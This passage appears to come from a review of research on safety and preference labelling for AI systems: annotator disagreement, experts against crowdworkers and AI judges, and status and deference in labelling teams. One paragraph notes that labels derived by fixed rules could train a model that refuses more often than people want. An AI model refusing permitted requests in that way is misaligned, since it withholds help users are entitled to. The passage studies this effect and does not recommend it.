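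But disagreement can also come from mistakes. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to separate the causes by reanalysing DICES. They used each person's labels to derive a short set of rules that predicted when that person would call a reply unsafe. In validation tests, mostly on labels from AI judges, such rules matched 71 to 91 per cent of the labels. They then compared each person's rules with rules derived from the specialists' labels.

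Some annotators called a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, even though the chatbot's reply was fine. They had misread the task and needed better training. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. The company's policy didn't clearly cover that case and needed rewriting. Annotators also differed by age or education. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot answered kindly before asking about Mount Everest. Millennial annotators tended to call this unsafe, while older ones were more likely to accept it, a difference in values that neither training nor a clearer policy would remove.

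Oesterling and colleagues found that a majority vote hid many replies that a particular group considered unsafe. They suggest adding each group's rules to the majority's, so that a reply counts as harmful if any group's rules flag it. This protects minorities who want more caution. But because the added rules can only make a reply less acceptable, a group that thinks the chatbot refuses too often couldn't use them to express that view.

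People's backgrounds may also explain less than this research suggests. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. People disagreed most about requests of moderate to high harm, such as a question about which objects the academic literature mentions most often in cases of self-harm. Those who had encountered more abuse online gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. Yet demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings, or 7 per cent when Li and colleagues allowed traits to interact, while features of the requests explained 27 per cent. The figures for traits are low partly because of the study's design, in which most of the variation was between requests. Even so, a requester who hires one person from each demographic group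 can't assume that each will represent the group's views.

Some labels may not reflect any view the annotator holds. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many people asked to compare answers have no stable preference between them, and that requesters should test for one before designing systems to respect it. A simple test is to ask the same person again later. Someone who calls a joke offensive on Monday and harmless on Thursday, for no reason they can give, hasn't revealed a value that the developer must accommodate. Annotators can also agree without sharing a view. Munir and colleagues describe low-paid annotators who give the answer they think the requester wants, because an honest one could cost them money. A requester who wants to learn what people value therefore has to check that their answers are stable and protect them from penalties for unusual ones.

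### Labels that mix fact and value

Many safety labels depend on facts as well as values, so expertise can matter in safety labelling even if nobody is an expert on values. Suppose a user who wants to lose weight asks an assistant how long a person can safely fast, and it gives a number of days. One annotator marks the answer unsafe because the number is dangerously high. Another thinks the number is right but marks the answer unsafe because they believe an assistant shouldn't encourage fasting. Only the first reason requires medical knowledge. In a similar case from DICES, the chatbot appeared to recommend tea for a cough. College-educated annotators tended to call this unsafe, while people with a high school education or less tended to call it safe. They may have disagreed about tea, or about whether a chatbot should give medical advice.

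Coyne's main proposal is to split up such questions and collect labels for each one separately. Doctors could judge whether following the fasting advice would injure someone. A representative group could judge how much risk is acceptable when an adult asks for the information. The company could decide the tone. Each group would get instructions that suit its role, and the requester would check doctors' labels for agreement but not the public's. This would cost more, and somebody would still have to decide how to weigh the judgements when they conflict. Coyne replies that a single overall label already contains such a weighting, which nobody has stated or defended.

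*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason for caution about the final step. The researchers wrote simple rules for office clothing, school meals, dogs in flats and online comments. Some participants saw the rule and said whether a picture or comment broke it. Others did not see the rule and said only whether certain features were present, such as high sugar content in a meal. The researchers then applied the rule to those factual answers themselves. For each rule, twenty people judged each of 2,000 items under each condition.

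The factual answers implied more violations than the direct judgments did, although the two methods should have agreed because each rule depended only on the listed features. The average difference was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Telling people how their factual answers would be used did not close the gap. People apparently become more lenient when they know they are judging whether somebody has broken a rule.

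If safety labels work the same way, a developer who asks doctors for facts and then applies a fixed rule will train a model that refuses more often than people would want. Someone who prefers strict rules could answer that the lenient participants were wrong. Even if those participants were right, the result counts only against calculating the verdict automatically, and doctors and the representative group could still divide the work. The doctors could report how likely the fasting advice is to hurt someone, and the group could read that report before deciding whether the answer is acceptable. Balagopalan and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, and it would work only if the doctors could describe the risk in terms that lay people can weigh.

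## Do credentialed experts give better labels?

Asking doctors for the medical facts makes sense only if they judge those facts better than other annotators do. When a doctor and a crowdworker label the same answer differently, the doctor's label may be more accurate, or the doctor may only have applied a different standard. Suppose a chatbot tells a user with kidney disease that ibuprofen is safe to take every day. If a doctor marks the answer unsafe and a crowdworker marks it safe, the doctor is right, because ibuprofen can harm damaged kidneys. But if the chatbot gives the correct warning in one blunt sentence, and the doctor rates it highly because it is clear while the crowdworker rates it low because it is cold, neither is mistaken, because they are judging different qualities.

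To tell such cases apart, a researcher needs an answer that doesn't depend on either group's opinion, such as whether a program runs or a patient recovered. The GPQA science questions, on which specialists far outscored outsiders, come close to having such answers. Most studies that compare experts with other annotators instead measure how often people agree, so the reader has to work out whether a difference comes from knowledge or taste.

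### Experts and crowdworkers on the same comparisons

MultiPref, a public collection of preference labels, allows a direct comparison because two crowdworkers and two people described as experts labelled each of its 10,461 pairs of answers. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts gave different labels to 50.1 per cent of the pairs, counting a tie as a label. The experts' verdict on about half the collection therefore depends on an arbitrary rule for settling their disagreements, so Jha concentrated on the 2,885 pairs on which neither group disagreed internally. The experts and crowdworkers gave different labels to 23.6 per cent of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2 per cent. Jha treats 9.2 per cent as a minimum, since pairs that divide neither group are probably easier.

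Some of these reversals would occur even if the experts knew nothing that the crowdworkers didn't. Suppose that every annotator, expert or not, has an 80 per cent chance of choosing the better answer. Among the items on which both groups of two are unanimous, the share with opposite winners would be

2 × 0.8² × 0.2² / (0.8² + 0.2²)² = 0.0512 / 0.4624 ≈ 0.11

Ordinary inconsistency could therefore produce reversals on 11 per cent of items, slightly more than Jha found. A second collection, MT-Bench, also suggests that expertise isn't the main cause. Jha compared the benchmark's authors with experts they had recruited. Both groups were knowledgeable, but they chose opposite winners on 8.5 per cent of 246 items, almost as often as experts and crowdworkers did.

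The MultiPref experts also did not differ much from the crowdworkers. They were platform workers who had passed a screening, so the collection's creators call the experts' work "expert crowdworker annotations". Comparing the two groups tests the value of screening more than the value of a medical degree or a legal career.

Jha then ranked the six models in MultiPref by how often their answers won, and the order was the same with either group's labels. Changing the group typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 percentage points, and most of the models were further apart than that. The gaps between neighbouring models shrink as more models are ranked. Jha estimates a 28 per cent chance that changing the annotators would alter the order of at least one pair among six models, rising to 86 per cent for ten and more than 99.9 per cent for twenty.

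A developer who only wants to find the best of a few models may therefore get the same result from either group. A reward model, however, learns from individual labels, so the reversals don't cancel out before training. Jha expects the choice of annotators to matter more for reward models but did not train any.

### Why some clinicians agree and others don't

Mental health is a harder test of expertise, since a bad answer can contribute to a death. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages from people with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or ADHD. After practising together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists worked alone, scoring each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential for harm.

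Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers:

ICC = V(answers) / (V(answers) + V(raters))

Here V(answers) is the variance due to the answers, and V(raters) is the variance due to the raters' habits and inconsistencies. Researchers often call values below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists' values ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly a chatbot explains its limits) to 0.295 for active listening. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores made the labels steadier, but the highest value was still only 0.556.

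The psychiatrists disagreed more when the stakes were higher. Their scores differed from the mean of the three by an average of 0.60 points on answers about suicidal thoughts and 0.57 on answers about self-harm, compared with 0.46 on answers about ADHD. They disagreed as much on answers about hallucinations as on those about suicide.

The disagreement also had a consistent direction. A psychiatrist the researchers call Expert A gave a higher score than Expert C in 52 per cent of comparisons and a lower one in only 15 per cent. In interviews, Expert A said they first asked whether an answer could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and thought that a safe but cold answer might drive them away. Expert C looked for signs that the answer would suit people from different cultures. Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are three defensible ways of practising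 psychiatry, and that an average of the scores represents none of them.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) found much higher agreement among clinicians in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. They were checking VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. Six clinicians (two psychologists and four counsellors or family therapists) read 90 conversations between a chatbot and an AI system playing a user, with three clinicians judging each conversation on five aspects of safety. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists scored 0.147 overall on the same statistic, so the choice of formula doesn't explain the gap.

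The selection of cases probably explains part of it. An intraclass correlation falls when the answers are all much alike, even if the raters are just as careful. Suppose V(raters) is 0.5 for two sets of cases. If the answers in the first set have a variance of 0.2, the correlation is 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29. If those in the second have a variance of 1.5, it is 1.5 / 2.0, or 0.75.

The answers Jafari's psychiatrists judged seem to have varied little in how harmful they were. The average scores for severity of potential harm were between 3.94 and 4.73, on a rubric where 5 means no foreseeable harm. (One passage in the paper has the scale reversed, with high scores meaning more harm.) In the VERA-MH study, by contrast, 31 per cent of the clinicians' ratings were "best practice", 34 per cent were "suboptimal" and 24 per cent were "high potential for harm". Differences that large are easier to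 notice. Some VERA-MH conversations contained no sign of suicide risk, which made several ratings automatic, but agreement was about the same when Bentley and colleagues left those conversations out.

The rubrics also differed. VERA-MH's clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about safety or suicidal thoughts. Jafari's psychiatrists used broad scales that sometimes combined two requirements. On the boundaries scale, a score of 2 described an answer that gave no disclaimer and strayed into diagnosis or treatment, and a score of 4 described one that stated its role clearly and recommended professional care. An answer that recommended a therapist but never mentioned that it came from an AI fitted neither description.

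Expert C gave a high score only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, so 92 per cent of the answers got a 2. Expert A was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Expert C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that Expert A gave a 4. Jafari and colleagues see this as a conflict of values that no rubric could resolve. VERA-MH's designers chose a side before anyone started labelling. Under their rules, a chatbot that fails to mention that it is an AI is suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm, and a clinician who thought the omission was dangerous still had to follow those rules. Much of the agreement in the VERA-MH study may therefore show that clinicians can apply a standard somebody else wrote, which doesn't establish that the standard is right.

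VERA-MH's clinicians also had more context. They read conversations of up to 20 turns, while Jafari's psychiatrists saw one message and one answer and had to imagine who had written the message. Expert B said, "I might imagine a different person than you do."

Evidence from other fields of medicine supports this explanation. In HealthBench, OpenAI's large test of medical answers, physicians decided whether each answer met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 of these decisions, each made by at least two physicians, and found that they disagreed on 22.5 per cent. In a smaller set, other physicians had already marked which questions were uncertain, and why. Physicians disagreed 28.0 per cent of the time when information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13.2 per cent when nothing was uncertain.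 When the only uncertainty was in medical knowledge itself, they disagreed 13.4 per cent of the time, about as often as when nothing was uncertain. Requesters could reduce some disagreement by giving experts more information about the patient, but most would probably remain, because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3 per cent of the variation.

HealthBench doesn't test what happens when a requester replaces a broad scale with a checklist, because all its criteria were yes-or-no questions. Its results therefore don't rule out the rubric as an explanation, even though the criterion physicians were applying accounted for only about 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in whether they disagreed.

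Another difference is that VERA-MH's clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test. The researchers trained them, checked their agreement after every 30 conversations and gave them general feedback. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that shared habits at one company may have raised the result. Even so, the three clinicians were not unanimous on a quarter of the ratings. When two of them differed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". A single item on the form could move a rating from one extreme to the other.

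The two studies differ in too many ways to say exactly how much each difference matters. The rubric and the range of cases look most important, since both would greatly affect agreement even among identical clinicians. Jafari's psychiatrists could test this by rating the same 360 answers again with a VERA-MH-style form. Neither study included lay annotators, so neither can show that clinicians label these answers better than anyone else would.

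### Whether a reply made someone feel understood

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2025) compared experts with crowdworkers and AI judges on 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support. The annotators answered up to nine questions about each conversation, such as whether the supporter had encouraged the other person to say more. The three experts, who all co-wrote the paper, were two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar whom one of the professors had trained.

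Pairs of experts agreed with each other at a median weighted kappa of 0.58. Median agreement with the experts was 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.60 for the main AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The AI judge had an advantage because its instructions included a summary of the research on empathy and three examples that experts had scored. Most of the crowdworkers had little or no training, and they gave higher ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

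One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts thought this dismissed the other person's feelings by treating their trouble as something everyone goes through. Of four crowdworkers, one agreed, but the others thought the remark validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more or showed understanding. Kumar and colleagues suggest that lay annotators give credit for good intentions, whereas experts judge the words.

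Experts agreed well about things they could point to in the text. Their median kappa was 0.77 on whether the supporter gave practical advice and 0.76 on whether the supporter explored the other person's experience, but 0.29 on whether the reply conveyed an understanding of that experience. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports a similar spread for two experts who rated 60 emotional-support answers, with a kappa of 0.80 on soothing and only 0.40 on endorsing. Because agreement varies by question while an expert's credential stays the same, a single figure for how reliable experts are has little meaning.

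Part of Kumar's data has something close to an independent answer to check the labels against. The people who had described their problems also rated how the replies made them feel, on six qualities such as feeling understood and cared for, and the annotators had to predict those feelings. The crowd annotators, who had no credentials, did this better than the experts. Their predictions matched the person's own ratings with a median kappa of 0.33, compared with 0.11 for the experts.

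Kumar and colleagues are cautious about this result, because both the crowdworkers and the people seeking support may have given high ratings out of politeness. Shared politeness alone wouldn't produce a kappa of 0.33, since kappa corrects for chance. But the experts' severity could have lowered their score. The version of kappa that Kumar and colleagues use is, in effect,

κ = 2 × cov(a, b) / (var(a) + var(b) + (mean of a − mean of b)²)

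where a and b are two sets of ratings, var is how much each set varies and cov is how far they rise and fall together. Suppose an expert puts every reply in exactly the same order as the people who received them, but always scores two points lower. If each set has a variance of 1, kappa is 2 / (1 + 1 + 4), or 0.33. The expert knows precisely which replies worked better and still gets a poor score for being strict. A low kappa can therefore mean an inaccurate judge or a judge with a harsher standard. A correlation, which ignores such a shift, would help to separate them.

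Even if the experts predict people's feelings less well, their ratings could still be useful, because they may recognise a supportive habit that helps people over time but feels less comforting in the moment. A developer who wants users to leave a conversation feeling heard should give weight to the users' own reports, but has more reason to ask the professors if the goal is for a chatbot to follow good counselling practice.

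### Crowdworkers who agree with each other but not with experts

Kumar's crowdworkers agreed at least loosely with the experts. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) describes a case, SummEval, where the two groups' ratings barely agreed. In SummEval, 16 automatic systems each summarized the same 100 news articles, producing 1,600 summaries. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the facts in the article.

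One crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not clicking at random. But their average had a correlation of only 0.006 to 0.072 with the experts' average, depending on the quality they were rating. A requester who hired only the crowdworkers and checked only whether they agreed with each other would not have noticed that their ratings differed from the experts'.

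Narayanan found that differences between the summarising systems explained 18 to 34 per cent of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1 per cent of the variation in the crowd's, which is no more than chance would produce. The article being summarised explained more of the variation in the crowd's ratings, at 11 to 16 per cent. The crowdworkers may have been reacting to something that all 16 summaries of an article shared, such as how interesting the story was. The crowd's ratings would not have helped a developer choose the best summarising system.

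The disagreement over factual consistency is harder to explain as a difference in standards than the disagreement over fluency, since anyone can check a summary against the article. If some systems invented facts more often than others, as the experts' ratings imply, the crowd's labels did not show it. This is probably the best evidence in these studies that experts gave more accurate labels and did not merely apply a different standard. It would be stronger if Narayanan had compared both groups' labels with a verified list of errors.

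The experts also worked under better conditions. They rated the summaries twice, and the second time they could see one another's earlier scores. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.41 in the first round, below the crowd's 0.49, and rose to 0.71 in the second. Seeing colleagues' scores may have helped them catch mistakes or led them to conform. Either way, their high final agreement came largely from the procedure. Narayanan warns readers not to conclude that crowdworkers do poor work. The crowdworkers in this study were screened native English speakers who earned an average of $12 an hour.

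Narayanan cites a 2021 machine translation study by Markus Freitag and colleagues, in which professional translators ranked translation systems very differently from crowdworkers. The translators marked errors using a detailed scheme, while the crowdworkers gave overall scores, so this study, too, can't separate the effect of training from the effect of method.

An AI judge's agreement with experts does not show that the experts are right, because its training and instructions may only have given it a standard similar to theirs. In SummEval, a judge's ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowd's. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models and crowdworkers with the human coders of 14 research papers. The models' average agreement with those coders was 0.329 and the crowd's was 0.199. But all three AI judges that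 Jha tried on MultiPref agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by about 4 to 7 percentage points.

### How steady an expert's own standard is

The comparisons so far treat each expert as having one opinion of each item. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), nine people with experience in language technology or the IT industry scored business proposals that AI systems had written from patents. About three months later, they scored some of the proposals again. Only 37.5 per cent of the repeated scores matched the originals, and all the others differed by one point. The reported percentages are all multiples of 12.5, so there may have been very few repeated scores.

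Experts can be inconsistent about medical diagnoses as well as business ideas. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline condition, they repeated their first diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time. If an expert changes a label without new information and the question has a right answer, at least one of the two labels is wrong. If the question has no right answer, the expert's standard has shifted, and a model trained on the first set of labels would learn a view the expert no longer holds. Neither Jafari and colleagues nor HealthBench had anyone judge the same item twice, so their results can't show how consistent those experts were.

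Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to write down how they scored proposals. The researchers then edited a small language model directly to try to make it imitate each expert. Giving the model an expert's professional background helped in most cases. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered the model's accuracy for seven of the nine experts and raised it for one. Lin and colleagues infer that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. Wilensky thought this kind of knowledge gave an occupation its strongest claim to authority.

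Another possible explanation is that the experts were rationalising, since they wrote their criteria after scoring. The model may also have been too weak to use long instructions. On average, it matched an expert's exact score 36 per cent of the time for technical validity but only 4 per cent of the time for innovativeness. Random guessing on a five-point scale would match 20 per cent of the time. A result so far below chance probably means the model's scores were consistently too high or too low, which doesn't show that the expert's standard is hard to explain.

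Written criteria worked much better in the VERA-MH study. When Bentley and colleagues gave an AI judge the clinicians' 30-item form, its ratings agreed with the clinicians' majority view at an alpha of 0.81. The form covers behaviour visible in the conversation, such as whether the chatbot named a crisis service. Innovativeness, by contrast, depends on what already exists in the market and on what the expert finds exciting, and neither is in the proposal. A requester can therefore replace some of an expert's judgement with a checklist, but mainly when the text being labelled contains the evidence.

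### How the answer depends on the task

Credentialed experts give more accurate labels when a question has a right answer that most people don't know and can't easily find. GPQA shows this most clearly, and questions about drug interactions or the validity of a contract are probably similar. The accuracy comes from knowledge, which people such as Patton's community members can have without a credential. Experts also need enough information to apply their knowledge. A cardiologist who isn't told which other drugs a patient takes may do little better than guess about an interaction.

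A credential adds little for the many safety labels that need only fluent reading and some familiarity with public life. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hostility to immigrants on TikTok, an expert labelled 120 comments without seeing the crowdworkers' labels and agreed with their majority on 88.3 per cent. Agreement was 96.3 per cent on comments where the crowdworkers had been unanimous and 71.8 per cent where they had been divided. The expert applied the anti-immigrant label about as often as the crowd did, to 36 comments against 38. With only one expert, the study can't show whether the expert's labels on the divided comments were better readings or just one more opinion.

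In matters of taste, credentialed experts mostly apply a different standard. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked people to compare short passages imitating famous authors, without telling them whether a person or a chatbot had written each one. Twenty-eight of the readers had trained in leading American creative writing programmes, and 516 were college-educated members of the public. When judging the quality of the writing, the trained readers chose the chatbot's passage about 27 per cent of the time and the general readers about 57 per cent, going by the reported odds. The trained readers tended to mark down passages that an AI detector could recognise, partly because of their clichés, but the general readers didn't seem to.

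No fact about the passages makes either group wrong. The trained readers agreed with one another more than the public did (kappa of 0.41 against 0.08), but people who studied in similar programmes might well share a taste. The trained readers had also written the human passages, although nobody judged their own. A literary magazine would want the trained readers' labels, while a company whose customers want bedtime stories might do better with the public's.

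The difference between the groups also depended on what they were reading. When the researchers trained a model on each author's complete works, it lost most of its clichés, and both groups then preferred its passages to the human ones, the trained readers 58 per cent of the time and the public 70 per cent. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar comparison, based on majority votes, in which the gap between experts and lay readers on quality fell from 38.7 percentage points before this training to 6.7 after it. Groups with different standards give the same label whenever an answer satisfies both standards, so a requester who finds that experts and crowdworkers agree about one model's output can't assume that they will agree about the next model's.

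Emotional support in a crisis is the hardest case because it involves both knowledge and values, and the outcomes that could test a label come too late. Whether an answer was good depends on whether the person sought help, stayed in treatment and survived, which may take months to become clear. The reminder Expert C insists on, that the chatbot is an AI, might save lives by sending people to a doctor. As Jafari and colleagues point out, it might also put off someone who has nobody else to talk to. If researchers knew the outcomes, they could say whether Expert C or Expert A better judged what helps. Without them, a requester who hires a psychiatrist is choosing a standard as well as buying knowledge, and another psychiatrist might apply a different standard.

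## Does status decide whose label is kept?

If a psychiatrist and a crowdworker disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is safe, the requester may keep the psychiatrist's label because she is more likely to be right, or just because she is a psychiatrist, without any evidence of how well she judges chatbots. An observer can't tell which reason the requester had. If the person with the higher rank is no more accurate, a requester who goes by rank will throw away some of the better labels.

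### How rank turns into influence

The main account of how this happens is Berger, Cohen and Zelditch's *Status Characteristics and Social Interaction* (1971), which starts from earlier research on small groups. In B-26 bomber crews, pilots had more influence on group decisions than navigators, and navigators had more than gunners. Pilots prevailed even when they were wrong, and even when the task was to make up a story, which has nothing to do with flying. On ward rounds in a psychiatric hospital, the most passive junior doctor participated more than the most assertive nurse. Jurors' sex and occupation affected how much they participated, whether they became foreman and how competent the other jurors thought they were.

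Berger and colleagues define a status characteristic as a trait that people rank from better to worse and from which they infer other traits. It is diffuse if people also infer something very general from it, such as intelligence. Sex, race and occupation can work this way. When members of a group differ on such a characteristic, they expect more of the person who ranks higher, including at the group's task, even if they have no reason to think that rank helps with it. Berger and colleagues call this the burden of proof process, because people treat status as relevant unless they already believe that it isn't. Few people would expect a professor to beat a student at basketball, because they already think academic rank and athletic ability are unrelated.

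Because of these expectations, group members ask the higher-ranking person for an opinion more often, and that person speaks more, gets more approval and changes more minds. Suppose a doctor and a translator have to agree on whether a chatbot's joke is offensive. Medical training doesn't help with judging jokes, but the translator has probably never concluded that doctors are no better at it. On this theory, the translator will therefore tend to defer to the doctor.

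*Status Characteristics and Social Interaction* also reports a direct test with 180 Air Force sergeants. Sergeants paired with an officer formed low expectations of themselves, while those paired with an airman, who ranked below them, formed high ones. Their own rank can't explain the difference because it was the same in both groups.

The theory applies only to groups whose members want to find the right answer and are free to adopt one another's opinions. It covers annotators who meet to discuss a disputed label, but not those who never see one another's labels. When NVIDIA averaged the three closest scores for each HelpSteer3 item, no annotator could use rank to sway another. Status could have mattered only at other stages, such as hiring or writing the guidelines.

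### Who counts as an expert in a work team

In *Recognizing and utilizing expertise in work groups*, Bunderson (2003) tested the theory on self-managed production teams at a large American technology company. Team members used both task-related cues, such as experience, and social categories, such as sex and ethnicity, to decide who was an expert. Task-related cues predicted their judgements better in teams that had worked together longer and shared decisions more widely, while social categories predicted them better in newer teams with more centralised control. Teams performed better when influence followed the task-related cues, but Bunderson did not assign people to teams at random, so good management may explain both the performance and the pattern of influence.

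Status affected influence only by changing who seemed to be an expert, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Work groups perform best when expertise is judged from task-relevant cues* (2004), a summary of the research. A formal leadership role was a separate source of influence. An annotator may therefore defer to a reviewer because the reviewer seems to know better, or only because the reviewer is in charge. Proof of the annotator's skill could change who seems to know better, but not who is in charge.

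Education is a task-related cue, but people don't always give it the same weight. In *By Whom and When Is Women's Expertise Recognized?*, Joshi (2014) had members of science and engineering teams judge one another's expertise. All About Work's *How Gender Affects Perceptions of Team Members' Expertise* (2014) reports that the first study covered 215 people in 32 teams, which were 23 per cent women on average. Women gave higher ratings to more educated colleagues of either gender. Men rated all men above all women, regardless of education, and gave the most educated women the lowest ratings.

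The second study covered 192 people in 31 teams, which were 48 per cent women on average. In these teams, men who identified strongly with their gender tended to give women lower ratings the more educated the women were. Joshi returned to both workplaces 8 to 16 months after the first visits and found that people's perceived expertise strongly predicted how much their teams used their expertise.

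Education isn't the same as skill, so some of the low ratings may have been accurate. But a lack of skill doesn't easily explain why only men rated more educated women as less expert. Joshi concludes that recognition of expertise depended less on the sex and education of the person being judged than on who was judging and how the two were related. In Penn State's *Further gender integration in science, engineering could spark innovation*, she warns that women may gain little at work from further education if colleagues give it so little weight. By the same reasoning, colleagues might not take two annotators with the same degree equally seriously.

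Annotators who work remotely may not know one another's sex, age or ethnicity, and Bunderson left open whether his results apply to virtual teams without such cues. A job title or a platform's badge may then be the only sign of status. Some of these signs are poor guides to skill, including the proxies requesters use on crowd platforms and the expert titles that some platforms revoke without explanation.

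### Who has the last word on a label

The most detailed evidence on rank in labelling comes from Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*. They spent several weeks at two image-labelling companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and conducted 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers. Reviewers checked the annotators' labels, quality analysts or managers checked the reviewers' work, and the client had the final say. Annotators in Buenos Aires earned $1.70 an hour, the legal minimum. People higher up had better pay, higher status and more authority to decide what an image showed.

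When annotators were unsure of a label, they usually asked the person above them instead of settling it with one another. Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, said she took questions she couldn't answer to the team leader, who could pass them to the quality analysts and finally to the client. On an earlier project, she had been certain that she understood the instructions until the client corrected her work and she concluded that "I had been wrong all along".

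On another project, a prospective client wanted the team to count and classify vehicles in petrol station video, and let them choose the categories. They started with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. They were uneasy about having this freedom. Nati, the quality analyst, said, "We try to guess what the client would value the most."

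A client of the Sofia company wanted faces sorted by sex, age and ethnicity. The seven ethnic categories were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. None was an obvious fit for people from the Middle East, where about 98 per cent of the company's workers came from. Yet Ali, who managed the project, said nobody had asked him any questions about it, and he thought it was easy to see who was over 65. Many of the annotators had limited English, so they may have had doubts they couldn't easily express to the researchers.

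Berger and colleagues would predict this deference, but it has other possible causes. The client pays for the work and knows what the product is for. Annotators who depend on the income, like the workers in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, may obey a client without thinking the client is more competent. Elisabeth's remark is better evidence for the theory because she changed her mind about who was right. But she may have had good reason to, if the dispute was about what the client meant.

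In *Discipline and Label*, Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024) write that annotators seldom have a way to question the labels they apply, which reinforces the idea that whoever pays decides what the data mean. They cite Miceli and colleagues' fieldwork for this, so their claim isn't separate evidence.

Published research often gives no reason for treating someone as an expert. Díaz and Smith found that 51 of their 112 papers had no explicit criterion for who was an expert or a non-expert, and in 29 papers they couldn't infer one either. One paper's "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. The criteria they could identify were usually profession (31 papers) or education and certification (30 papers). Experts supplied data for training or testing, such as labels, in 37 instances but helped to formulate the problem in only 4, so even people called experts rarely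 had a say in what a system should predict. Díaz and Smith searched only the titles of papers, which favours papers that treat expertise as a main theme, and those should, if anything, define it more carefully than most.

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey, used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. The papers reported the annotators' expertise for 86.5 per cent of tasks. This does not necessarily contradict the findings above, because a paper can report that its annotators were medical experts without explaining how the researchers chose them. The 86.5 per cent also probably includes tasks coded as needing no specialist knowledge. Expertise was hard to code, too. The model's chance-corrected agreement with the checked answers was only about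 0.40 for level of expertise, compared with 0.69 for training.

For just 18.7 per cent of tasks, the papers reported whether annotators had been trained, and for 24 per cent, how well they knew the language. Readers are therefore much more likely to learn what kind of people the annotators were than whether they had been trained.

Many papers also leave out how the researchers settled disagreements. The survey does show that rank doesn't always decide which label is kept. In rating tasks on social topics such as hate speech and humour, researchers rarely asked an expert to decide. Half of the recorded methods for these tasks were majority votes, and a quarter kept the full spread of opinions.

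In the labelling fieldwork, people at two companies passed doubtful cases upwards, and the client's interpretation prevailed. The reviews show that researchers often call people experts without giving a reason and seldom involve them in framing the problem. The rest is an inference from studies of bomber crews, juries, production teams and laboratories. None of the labelling studies tested whether people think a low-ranking annotator is less competent than an equally accurate colleague, or whether they give her label less weight for that reason. Miceli and colleagues also didn't compare the final labels with correct answers, so their fieldwork can't show that deference made the labels worse.

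A requester could cheaply test whether status decides whose label is kept by showing adjudicators pairs of conflicting labels on items with known answers, with the titles "physician" and "crowdworker" attached at random. If adjudicators chose the label marked "physician" more often, the title alone would be the reason.

### What deference can cost

Suppose an annotator and a reviewer each label 1,000 items as safe or unsafe. Each is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. On average, the results are:

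| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Annotator right** | 640 | 160 |
| **Annotator wrong** | 160 | 40 |

If the reviewer always prevails, 800 of the final labels are correct, exactly as many as if the requester had never hired the annotator. Now suppose a third person, who is equally accurate and also makes independent mistakes, settles the 320 disagreements. The accuracy of the final labels becomes

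0.64 + 0.32 × 0.80 = 0.896

The requester pays for 320 more judgements and gets 96 more correct labels, which reduces errors from 200 to 104. The remaining errors include the 40 items that the annotator and the reviewer both got wrong, because nobody disputes those. The gain is smaller if all three people tend to make the same mistakes.

Deference is harder to detect when annotators give way before they record a label, as the petrol station team did when they tried to guess the client's wishes. Suppose the annotator correctly guesses the reviewer's opinion on half of the 320 items where they would have disagreed, and adopts it. The reviewer is right about half of those 160 items, and the third person settles the other 160:

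0.64 + 0.16 × 0.50 + 0.16 × 0.80 = 0.848

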